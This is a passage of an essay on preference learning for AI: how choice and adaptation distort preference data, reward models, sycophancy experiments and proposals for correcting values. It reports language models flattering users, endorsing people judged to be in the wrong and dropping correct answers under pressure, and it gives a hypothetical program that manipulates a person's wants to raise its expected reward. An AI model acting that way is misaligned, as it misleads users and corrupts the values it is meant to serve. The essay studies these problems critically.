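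Later researchers used this as a control and looked for extra change when people chose after the first rating and before the second. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined such studies in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* and found that a modest effect remained. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) led people to believe that they had chosen between holiday destinations they couldn't consciously see, so the choices could not reflect any preference. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not to those a computer had chosen for them.

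Choosing seems to change preferences a little. This effect has better support than the effect of choice in the essay experiments, but self-justification may not be the cause, since people might instead just be paying more attention to what they chose. The evidence also comes mostly from small choices, such as snacks and holidays, and may not carry over to a career spent pursuing rank.

### Wanting less when less is on offer

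People may also stop wanting what they can't have. Elster's book on this subject, *Sour Grapes* (1983), is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls preferences that adjust to a person's limited options adaptive preferences. The fox doesn't choose to stop wanting the grapes, and may not notice that he has stopped. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately changing what one wants, as a Stoic does when he trains himself not to care about public office.

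People with little power are the obvious case. Suppose Clara, whose department has ignored her for twenty years, says she has no interest in being its head. She may never have wanted the job, or she may have lost interest after standing in for the head and finding the work dreary. Her preference is adaptive only if she wanted the job when she arrived and stopped wanting it because nobody was ever going to offer it to her.

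Elster suggests a rough way to tell such cases apart. If Clara learned from experience that she dislikes the work, a real chance of the job shouldn't change her mind. If she adapted to having no chance, her interest may well come back when she gets one. But a survey of only what she wants now can't separate the two.

An informed-preference account may not correct an adaptive preference, because such a preference need not rest on a mistake. Clara may know exactly what the job involves and how poor her chances are. She may also be glad that she no longer frets about rank, and then she would pass a test of endorsement too.

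There is less evidence about how often people lose a desire for power or status in this way. Mahadevan and colleagues found a weak link between having status and wanting it, which fits Elster's idea but could have other explanations.

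## What does a machine learn from distorted preference data?

A program that learned Clara's values from what she says now would record that she doesn't want to head her department, even if she says so only because she has adapted to never being offered the job. Most such programs learn from choices instead of survey answers. Developers show people two replies to the same question, ask which is better, and use thousands of these comparisons to estimate what makes a reply good. This works only if people's choices reflect their values in a known way, and a wish to feel justified can change how choices reflect values.

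### From choices to values

The usual assumption is that people tend to choose what they value more but sometimes slip, and that they slip less often when the options differ more. The logistic model makes this exact. It gives each reply a number for its value, and the chance that someone chooses reply A over reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

The log-odds of choosing A equal A's value minus B's. (The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B.) If the two replies are equally good, people choose A half the time. If A is better by 1, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3, 95% of the time.

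*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a more general rule that covers any number of options. The chance of each action is proportional to e^(α × expected utility). At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. With two options, the rule becomes the logistic model with the difference in value multiplied by α.

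To train a language model on such comparisons, developers usually first fit a reward model, a second program that scores replies. They adjust it until the differences between scores predict the raters' choices, then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. The reward model also scores replies that no rater has seen, so if flattery helped to predict the raters' choices, the training will favour it in conversations that nobody rated.

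### A quarrel among the ratings

Nadia has shouted at her flatmate over an unpaid bill, and she asks a chatbot whether she was in the wrong. Reply A says she had every right to be angry. Reply B says the flatmate should have paid, but Nadia owes her an apology for shouting. On reflection, Nadia would rate A 0.5 lower than B. But she is choosing just after the quarrel, and the pleasure of hearing she was right adds 1.5 to A's appeal. The log-odds of her choosing A are therefore −0.5 + 1.5 = 1.0, so she chooses it 73% of the time.

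A program that applies the logistic model without allowing for this bonus will estimate A's advantage as 1.0 when it is really −0.5, and so will rank the two replies in the wrong order. More data would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. With 1,000 ratings from people in Nadia's position, the 95% interval would run from about 0.86 to 1.14. With 100,000, it would run from 0.99 to 1.01.

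Someone with no part in the quarrel would choose A only 38% of the time. If half the ratings came from such people and half from people like Nadia, 55% would favour A, and the program would put it ahead by about 0.2. In this example, A comes out ahead whenever people like Nadia supply more than about 35% of the ratings. So it matters who does the rating. A user who clicks a thumbs-up after asking about her own quarrel has her conduct to defend, while a paid rater who compares replies to a stranger's question does not.

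### Why behaviour is not enough

The program could try to account for the bonus, but its only data is that Nadia chooses A 73% of the time, and many combinations of value and bonus fit that figure.

| How much better A is on reflection | What vindication adds | Log-odds | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +1.5 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |

In the bottom row A really is much better, but the rater distrusts praise and marks it down.

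Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function, which specifies how much she wants each thing she might do in each situation, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all her good sense and biases. An observer sees only her behaviour. To make his task as easy as possible, they assume that he already knows what she would do in every possible situation.

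Even then, her behaviour is compatible with any reward function at all. The proof is very short. Take any reward function, and pair it with a planner that produces her actual behaviour whatever she wants. Some of the explanations that fit are absurd:

- She wants nothing, and would act as she does regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
- She hates doing what she does, and picks the worst option every time.

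Each of these predicts her behaviour perfectly, but an assistant that acted on the wrong one could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow an earlier result showing that, whatever the assistant does, it will fall short on some reward function it can't rule out, by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and find that this doesn't help. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Each absurd explanation is such a description with a few lines added, which makes it about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing a sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite of everything and reliably fails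 to get it, also makes it barely longer.

They argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones because it would have to specify how strong each bias is. For example, in one experiment the digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for chocolate more than how much they would pay for wine. The result about simplicity also requires a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

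People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that nobody could get these assumptions from observation alone. The theorem therefore rules out only a program that starts with no assumptions, so one that starts with the right ones could still succeed.

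Many of these assumptions are uncontroversial. Nobody would conclude that the man drank petrol because he likes it. Assumptions about ambition are harder to agree on. Suppose a man has spent thirty years climbing the ranks of a company and says he did it for his family. He may love power and be misdescribing his motive, or he may love his family and have misjudged what they needed. If he keeps climbing after his children have left home, that suggests he loves power, but only if we assume he isn't acting out of habit.

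Looking inside the person might help, because opposite wants can lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only an unlikely pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he holds them. Alice matches his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

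If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code and see whether she was estimating Bob's cards from the odds or from his manner. This is how Yudkowsky's imagined machine finds out that Fred hates Steve. But this method works only if the labels in the code mean what they seem to mean, and a human brain has no such labels.

### Building the errors in

Evans and colleagues supply some of the missing assumptions by building specific errors into the model of the person. One is false belief, and another is a kind of impatience in which people divide the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures how impatient they are. With *k* = 1, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

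The method compares many possible people, who differ in what they want, what they believe, how impatient they are, whether they foresee their own impatience and how randomly they choose. It calculates how likely each would have been to act as the real person did, then uses Bayes' rule to combine that likelihood with how plausible each possible person was beforehand. This gives a probability for each explanation of the real person's behavior.

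In one example, a person looking for lunch walks past a doughnut shop and goes in on two days. On a third day she takes a longer route that avoids the shop and eats at a vegetarian café. A program that counted her choices would infer that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because a person who wants to eat there and knows she is easily tempted would have a reason to take the detour.

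Evans and colleagues also showed these three days to 50 people, and 54% thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. Even if the program's answers closely matched people's, that would show only that both rest on the same assumptions. The researchers say the field needs a better standard than human guesses.

A programmer could treat Nadia's choices in the same way, by adding a term for the pleasure of vindication. The programmer would first have to think of that pleasure, and then decide that it is an error. Impatience is an easier case, because an impatient person changes her mind within a month and often regrets what she did. A user who likes hearing that he deserves his promotion may never regret it, and may say it is part of what he wants from the conversation.

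### Learning the errors from data

Programmers can't list in advance every error people make, and a program that assumes the wrong one can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A program that attributed his late nights to impatience might infer that he enjoys them, and delete his draft so that he could write it again.

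The researchers tried to have a program learn people's errors along with what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that such a program needs a starting assumption, so they tried two. One version first studied tasks for which it already knew what the person wanted. The other started by assuming that the person makes no mistakes, then revised this to fit the data. The people were simulated. They moved around a small grid collecting rewards, and each type had its own flaw, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The researchers scored each version by how much of the available reward an ideal planner would collect using what the program had inferred.

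| What the program assumed | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| The person never errs | 67% |
| The person errs only at random | 80% |
| Errors learned from tasks with known wants | 90% |
| Errors learned, starting from no errors | 86% |
| Errors learned, with no starting assumption | 3% |

The bottom row gives an example of the theorem in an actual program. The program learned almost nothing useful about what people wanted when it had 8,000 examples of their behaviour but no starting assumption.

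Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed, because learning the errors required a neural network that planned only approximately. When the simulated person made no mistakes, the best learned version scored under 90%, while an exact calculation that assumed no mistakes scored 98%. But the exact calculation scored under 9% with some of the simulated people who also chose partly at random.

The most successful version would be difficult to apply to desires for power and status, because it needs cases in which somebody already knows what the person wants. The researchers had such cases because they could look up what a simulated person wanted. We have none for these desires, since nobody can look up how much a real candidate, for example, wants to rule.

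*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) also used simulations to measure how much a wrong assumption about a person's errors worsens a program's conclusions. If the person errs systematically and the program treats the errors as random, its conclusions can be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. A program that models the right kind of error does better than one that treats the errors as random, even if it gets the details slightly wrong.

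They also found that a person's errors can reveal what she wants. In their example, a sensible driver merges and stays in lane whether or not he likes speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side only if he likes speed, so his mistake shows a preference that can't be inferred from the sensible driver's behaviour. Self-justification might be informative in the same way. If Ana calmly accepts criticism of her chemistry but always prefers the reply that defends her when the subject is Marek's promotion, the difference suggests that she cares about rank. A program could use this only if it had a good model of when people defend themselves, and these simulations did not include that kind of error.

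### Flattering systems and the people who use them

The figures for Nadia are invented, but researchers have measured how people respond to sycophancy from AI systems, meaning excessive agreement with users or praise of them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by testing how common it is in 11 language models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because on ordinary requests for advice people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48% higher.

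Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the forum's rate of siding with the writer was 0% by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. A fair adviser might disagree with the forum sometimes, but probably not half the time.

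They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that sided with either them or the other person. The table shows how much endorsing replies, compared with critical ones, changed participants' answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

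| | Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's tone | Imagined quarrel, varying its supposed author | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

These results were not detectably different when the reply sounded warm rather than mechanical, or when participants thought a person rather than a machine had written it. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the flattering system more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair". Training a model on these quality ratings would teach it to flatter.

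Cheng and colleagues' experiments left out neutral replies because participants tended to read them as mild support. So we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In one of their studies, 1,099 people each had a single conversation. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot about a conflict did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that criticism accounts for part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found.

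Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 participants each talk to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and pick one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% picked the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it had understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one more often said it had given the most objective advice. Picking between chatbots is closer to the comparisons used to train language models than giving a single quality rating is. The reasons people gave also suggest that when they choose "the better reply", some mean the more useful advice and others mean the more sympathetic company.

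If the flattered user becomes surer that she was right, the system is also changing the person whose values it is meant to learn. Armstrong and Mindermann show why a program might do this deliberately. Suppose it can either satisfy a woman's present wants, which is worth 10, or push her into wanting something that is easy to supply. The second outcome is worth only 9 by her present wants, but 200 if her new wants are her real ones. A program that assigned just a 1% chance to the new wants being real would calculate an expected value of 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.9 from pushing her, so it would push. The 2026 experiments give no evidence that current chatbots plan in this way, but training on approval could have a similar result without any planning.

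### Accuracy and approval

People might put up with some flattery to get good advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one language model that differed only in their instructions. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were told to flatter, one mildly and one strongly. The researchers tested whether each version kept to correct answers while a simulated user argued for wrong ones. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions and rated it out of 5.

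| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Rating for respectfulness, compared with the accurate version | Rating for satisfaction, compared with the accurate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 82% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the accurate version least. They liked the flattering versions no better than the one without instructions, which already agreed with users often. This fits the work of Cheng and colleagues and suggests that agreeing more improves ratings only up to a point. A developer who trained on such ratings would have a reason to make the accurate version more agreeable, but little reason to go from ordinary agreeableness to extreme flattery.

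The two studies differ on whether flattery changes people's minds. Participants changed their opinions in 36% to 39% of the policy discussions, whichever version they talked to. In another study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised emails with the model's help, and the revised emails were about equally good in all four groups. One likely reason for the difference is that a person's view of plastic bags reflects on her less than her part in a quarrel does. If so, the bonus for vindication would be largest in conversations where people have the most to justify.

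Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so they did not test whether people prefer wrong answers. Their instructions may have made the accurate version sound colder as well as less agreeable, and they can't tell which of the two changes people disliked. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warmer tone didn't make people surer that they were right, but it might still make them like a chatbot more.

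### Flattery and ambition

None of these studies measured a desire for power or status. The respectfulness ratings measured how politely the chatbot seemed to treat people, and someone can want politeness without wanting to be looked up to. Similarly, Nadia may want to feel in the right just so she can stop feeling guilty, not because she wants to stand above the other person.

The closest measure comes from the longest study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a chatbot over three weeks or were in a control group that used none. Compared with the average person, people with the flattering chatbot did not rate themselves significantly higher than people with the neutral one did. They showed a slight tendency to rate themselves above people they knew, but this could easily have been chance (p = .08). The study also measured only where people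 thought they stood, not how much they wanted to stand higher.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot can satisfy a desire for status, since its praise doesn't raise anyone's standing at work. A user who enjoys the praise may want reassurance, or may be imagining that her colleagues would agree.

People's choices between chatbot replies could also hide their ambition. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot to comment on her application to head the department. One reply praises her commitment to the work, and another points out that she mentions Marek four times. If she picks the first, she shows which comment she would rather read. A program that took her choice as evidence of why she wants the job would repeat her friends' mistake.

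## How could the distortion be corrected, and who decides what to correct?

A program's developers could ask Ana better questions to find out why she picked one comment over the other. They could also judge the program by a standard other than her choices. Researchers have proposed both approaches, and both require somebody to decide which of Ana's wishes need correcting.

### Asking better questions

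The easiest remedy is to change who rates the replies, and when. Strangers to Nadia's quarrel have no conduct of their own to defend, but Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that raters who don't know a subject tend to judge answers by their fluency, confidence and length. Strangers also can't tell how much Ana wants to outrank Marek.

Nadia could instead rate the replies later. On reflection she rates the flattering reply 0.5 lower, and if the 1.5 that vindication adds halves every day, the log-odds of her choosing it after *t* days are

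−0.5 + 1.5 × (½)^*t*

Her chance of choosing it falls from 73% to 56% after one day and 47% after two. These figures assume that the pleasure of hearing that she was right halves each day, but it might grow if she spends those two days telling friends how badly her flatmate behaved.

Developers could also let people answer in their own words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries had written for an imaginary AI system. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and no other value came close to half. People meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. People also distinguished between what a system should do by default and on request, which a choice between two replies can't record.

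The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as people's first thoughts, not their considered views. The question was about how an AI system should behave, so it gave people little reason to mention their own ambitions. People can also ask for the truth and then not enjoy hearing it. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people liked the accurate version of the chatbot least.

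An interviewer can follow up on a first answer by asking Ana, for example, whether she would still want the headship if the dean made the appointments. Kazeev and Phan think such questions are a real improvement, but warn that people's existing beliefs can still colour their answers. The interviewer also has to guess which of Ana's beliefs is false.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a method based on interviews. A chatbot asked people how an AI system should answer a difficult request, and tried to draw out what they would pay attention to when choosing well. Participants then compared pairs of these values and judged whether a person who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. Their judgments form a "moral graph", in which arrows lead from each value to those that people consider wiser. The researchers tried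 the method with 500 Americans and three contentious requests, one about abortion. About 89% felt that the process had represented them well, and about as many thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't ranked as the wisest.

These figures show that people were satisfied with the process, but they might also be satisfied if it flattered them. If Ana told the interviewer that she wanted to beat Marek, other participants would probably judge a concern for the work to be wiser, and the graph would point away from rivalry. But she would have to mention the rivalry first. Kim and Pettit found that people say they strive for status less than others do, and a conversation about wisdom gives them another reason not to mention that striving.

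### Standards in place of preferences

Kazeev and Phan would replace people's approval with competence as the target for AI systems. Competence here means solving the user's actual problem, and systems would have to pursue it within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call these standards a floor, and would let systems adapt to local customs and values only while still meeting them.

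The limits are stricter than penalties, because a system that only lost points for lying would lie whenever a lie gained it more points than it lost. Under Kazeev and Phan's rule, the system chooses the most useful reply from those that are accurate, honest and lawful, and declines to answer if there are none. It may write a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial. It also may not exaggerate a patient's chances of recovery to get her to take her medicine, even if that would work. Kazeev and Phan would measure competence by results instead of ratings. In Nadia's case, whether she and her flatmate made up would matter more than whether she liked the reply.

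The floor mostly restricts how people pursue their ambitions. A system must not fabricate evidence, help with bribes or otherwise help its users gain "arbitrary power", so it could not forge a complaint against Marek for Ana. But Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as useful help, so the system could coach her to outrank him honestly. They remark that people pursue income and status past the point where these reliably bring well-being, but the floor would not require a system to discourage this. Lawfully gaining control over thousands of employees would not violate it either.

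Some of the evidence that preferences need overriding is weaker than Kazeev and Phan suggest. They cite a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting a job through personal connections was common. They also report that 68% of Europeans think bribery or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Both findings are about how people think things work, and people who think a practice is common may hate it. A better example is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe at work was never justifiable.

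Critics could object that the floor itself comes from one culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that they argue from within a tradition, but answer that each part of the floor can be tested by something other than its popularity, such as by comparing a system's claims with the facts or its stated confidence with its internal probabilities. These comparisons can measure honesty, but they don't explain why honesty should override what somebody wants. Kazeev and Phan add that these standards help with almost any goal, though they concede that this is less certain for honesty and lawfulness. An aspiring despot, for example, often does better by lying.

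*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, also rejects the idea that a system should match people's preferences. It proposes standards based on the system's social role, negotiated by the people with a stake in that role. Suppose Ana's university provides an AI careers adviser for all its staff. The agreed norms might require it to help her with her application and to keep Marek's confidential, whatever she would prefer. The adviser wouldn't need to work out how much she wants to beat him, so it would avoid much of the difficulty of inferring what people want from their behaviour.

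Kazeev and Phan reply that people with bad values may negotiate bad norms, which would then have the authority of an agreement. Ana's department, which has ignored Clara for twenty years, might agree on a system that keeps ignoring her. Clara would have the right to object, but she might not bother if she no longer expects anyone to listen. Both proposals rest mainly on argument, and neither has experimental evidence that people would be better off with such a system.

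### Desires that change along the way

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that researchers shouldn't treat preferences as fixed. They describe four layers of preference: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and broad values. All four can change. Adolescents, for example, are especially sensitive to their peers' approval, while older people care more about close relationships. A standard based on people's preferences at fifteen would probably give more weight to status than one based on their preferences at seventy.

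AI systems can also change what people want, so Kanwal and Tran include this effect in their model. At each step, the system's action and the way its designers present it affect the world, the person's beliefs and her preferences. The system aims at her well-being over the whole period, but it has to keep within certain limits. One of these restricts how much the layers of her preferences may conflict. If *D*ₜ measures the conflict at step *t*, the rule is

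*D*₀ + γ*D*₁ + γ²*D*₂ + … ≤ ε

Here γ is a number up to 1 that can give later conflicts less weight, and ε is the total conflict that the rule allows.

Suppose Ana wants to be a good colleague and also wants to beat Marek. A chatbot that encouraged the rivalry might raise the conflict from 0.1 in the first week to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in the next three. With γ = 1, the total would be 1.0. A chatbot that left the rivalry alone might keep the conflict at 0.1 a week, for a total of 0.4. If ε were 0.5, the rule would permit only the second chatbot.

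But a chatbot could reduce the conflict further by persuading Ana that being a good colleague doesn't matter. Another of Kanwal and Tran's rules limits how much she may regret the whole course of events when she looks back at the end. By then, though, she might be grateful, as Daniel might be after ten years as governor. They would therefore also limit how far a system may shift people's preferences. This should rule out the chatbot, but a limit strict enough to do so might also stop a good adviser from talking Ana out of her rivalry.

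Carroll and colleagues propose an even more cautious rule, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran reject this rule because it would often recommend doing nothing.

Kanwal and Tran have better evidence for the problem than for their solution. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed in their own posts. This shows that a platform can affect people's moods on a large scale, but not that it can make them want more power or status. Kanwal and Tran offer the model as a starting point for further work and don't settle how to measure the conflict between layers.

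### Evolved human nature

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that AI systems should look to biology to find out what human values are, and defines those values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have. These include wants that served our ancestors' own interests and the compromises that allowed them to live in groups. For example, a person may want all the money in every bank vault in town, but people also evolved to accept that most of it isn't theirs. The author doesn't expect these values to rank every outcome. They clearly rule out killing everybody, but leave many other choices open.

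The post doesn't discuss status. But if natural selection gave people a drive for rank, that drive counts as a human value on this definition, whether or not anyone approves of it on reflection. Only the compromises that people evolved for group life would limit it. One commenter objects that ambition and the desire to dominate would be even more dangerous in a machine than an instinct for self-preservation. On the survival instinct, the author answers that a machine should protect people's interests without having any of its own. This would also rule out a machine that wants to dominate people, but it leaves open how far a machine should help a person who wants to dominate others.

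The proposal also needs a way to deal with evolved desires that no longer suit our circumstances, such as a taste for sugar that leads to diabetes. The author admits that evolutionary psychology doesn't settle whether to respect these desires, and falls back on Yudkowsky's proposal to consider what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The desire for rank may or may not be outdated in this way, since it may still bring people allies and income or may only wear them out. When another commenter said that the proposal seemed to continue Yudkowsky's idea instead of replacing it, the author agreed that calling it an alternative was an oversimplification. He also concedes that much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible stories that are hard to test.

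### Who does the correcting?

Each of these proposals gives power to the people who carry it out. If they want more power, they can choose the details to suit themselves.

| Approach | What somebody has to choose | A choice that would suit someone who wanted power |
|---|---|---|
| Better questions | Whom to ask, and about what | Never ask whether the people in charge should stay in charge |
| A floor | Which standards to include, and how strictly to apply them | Apply lawfulness strictly where the chooser has influence over the law |
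| Negotiated norms | Who has a stake | Leave out the people most likely to object |
| Limits on changing desires | How large the limits are | Allow changes that make users dependent on the chooser's product |
| Evolved values | Which drives no longer suit us | Call rivals' ambition outdated and one's own a gift for leadership |

The sincerity of the person choosing is poor evidence that he is right. The head of an AI company may sincerely believe that he keeps control of a system only because others would misuse it. He may be right, but he would feel just as sincere if he had talked himself into believing it.

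Even if nobody corrects the preferences, someone still has to choose the raters and decide what to ask them, such as which reply is better. Kazeev and Phan observe that a system trained on "aggregate preference" in practice reflects whichever raters the developer could afford.

### Advice for a hostile builder

Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that the builders of a superintelligent machine should not write their own wishes into it. One of his reasons is that programmers are ordinary people who deserve no more say over the future than anybody else.

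He also thinks they would get it wrong. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the hypothetical example of the ancient Greeks telling such a machine to maximise glorious deaths in battle, which would leave later generations stuck with the instruction. A list of ten good principles would also leave out most of what people care about, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives. Yudkowsky expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, at least three would be wrong.

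If a machine carries out its builders' wishes, everyone else has a reason to fight for control of it. To find a rule that rivals could accept, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an American atheist who was building the same machine. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless, because he wouldn't do it. They need advice that would lead even a man they consider wicked to a good result, and then they should take it themselves. Yudkowsky thinks they would end up telling the American to extrapolate what all of humanity would want.

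Asking a builder to recommend the same rule to his rivals is a good test for disguised self-interest. Suppose he proposes to give extra weight to people who understand the technology, a rule that favours him without mentioning him. He may reconsider if he has to recommend it to a hostile company, whose engineers would then get the extra weight. The test works less well on a builder who is confident of winning and doesn't care what his rivals would accept. Yudkowsky sets aside projects whose leaders simply want to take over the world, so his argument is addressed to people who already want to be fair.

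Arbital compares people with different values to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. The physicists can still agree to settle the matter by experiment, and they will agree more easily before they know the result. People with different values might similarly agree on a procedure. But the physicists are both trying to measure the same thing. Arbital acknowledges that people may not all be asking the same moral questions, in which case even a perfect procedure might not bring them to agree.

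### Can a procedure be neutral?

Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". The builders have to choose whose wishes the machine will initially extrapolate. He would begin with everyone now alive and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees, so chimpanzees would have no say in that decision.

The builders also have to choose between one collective result and a separate result for each person. Yudkowsky prefers to start with a collective one, because humanity could later decide to give each person their own, but people who started with separate results would have no way to change the rules between them. However, a collective result allows a majority to coerce a minority. He accepts that if 80% of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He still refuses to add a bill of rights, because the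 programmers would then be imposing their own values. Someone who expected to be in the 20% could reply that leaving out a bill of rights imposes a risk on her.

Arbital had cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament, in which delegates for different views bargain over each decision. The outcome depends on what happens if they can't agree. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen delegate would then become dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this rule can favour people who want to hurt others, even though it treats everybody identically.

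Suppose 99% of people would use that power to create a world worth +1 to everyone, and the other 1% would create a hell worth −100 to everyone but themselves. A world with nothing good or bad in it is worth 0. For the majority, the random draw is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The majority would therefore do slightly better to hand over all the world's resources in return for a promise that nobody will create the hell. The 1% get everything because they are willing to do so much harm. Excluding malicious preferences, as Harsanyi wanted, would block this, but then somebody has to decide which preferences are malicious. In a 2023 note on the entry, Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg and wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to carry out the proposal.

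The builders may want to check the result before they let the machine act on it. Yudkowsky would let them stop the machine but not direct it. They might appoint what he calls a Last Judge, who looks at the predicted outcome and says only yes or no, which is one bit of information. If the builders can choose among *n* versions of the procedure, they have log₂ *n* bits of influence, or about 1.6 bits for three versions and 4 bits for sixteen. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, and calls it gerrymandering to search through many versions for one that suits oneself. Arbital also argues against making a dozen attempts, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

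A cap on bits limits how finely the builders can shape the outcome, but not how much they can gain from it. If one version would leave a builder in charge and another would remove him, he needs only one bit to choose the first. He may also honestly believe that the version that removed him was flawed.

Other people can make this harder for him. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of their floor with the reasons for it, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it. Arbital suggests that people agree on a procedure early and set up checks on whoever later has to carry it out. These checks might have to last a long time. The entry describes extrapolating humanity's wishes as far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, and recommends starting with a system that performs limited tasks. The people controlling that system would later have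 to give up control, and after ten years they might be as used to it as Daniel would be to his island.
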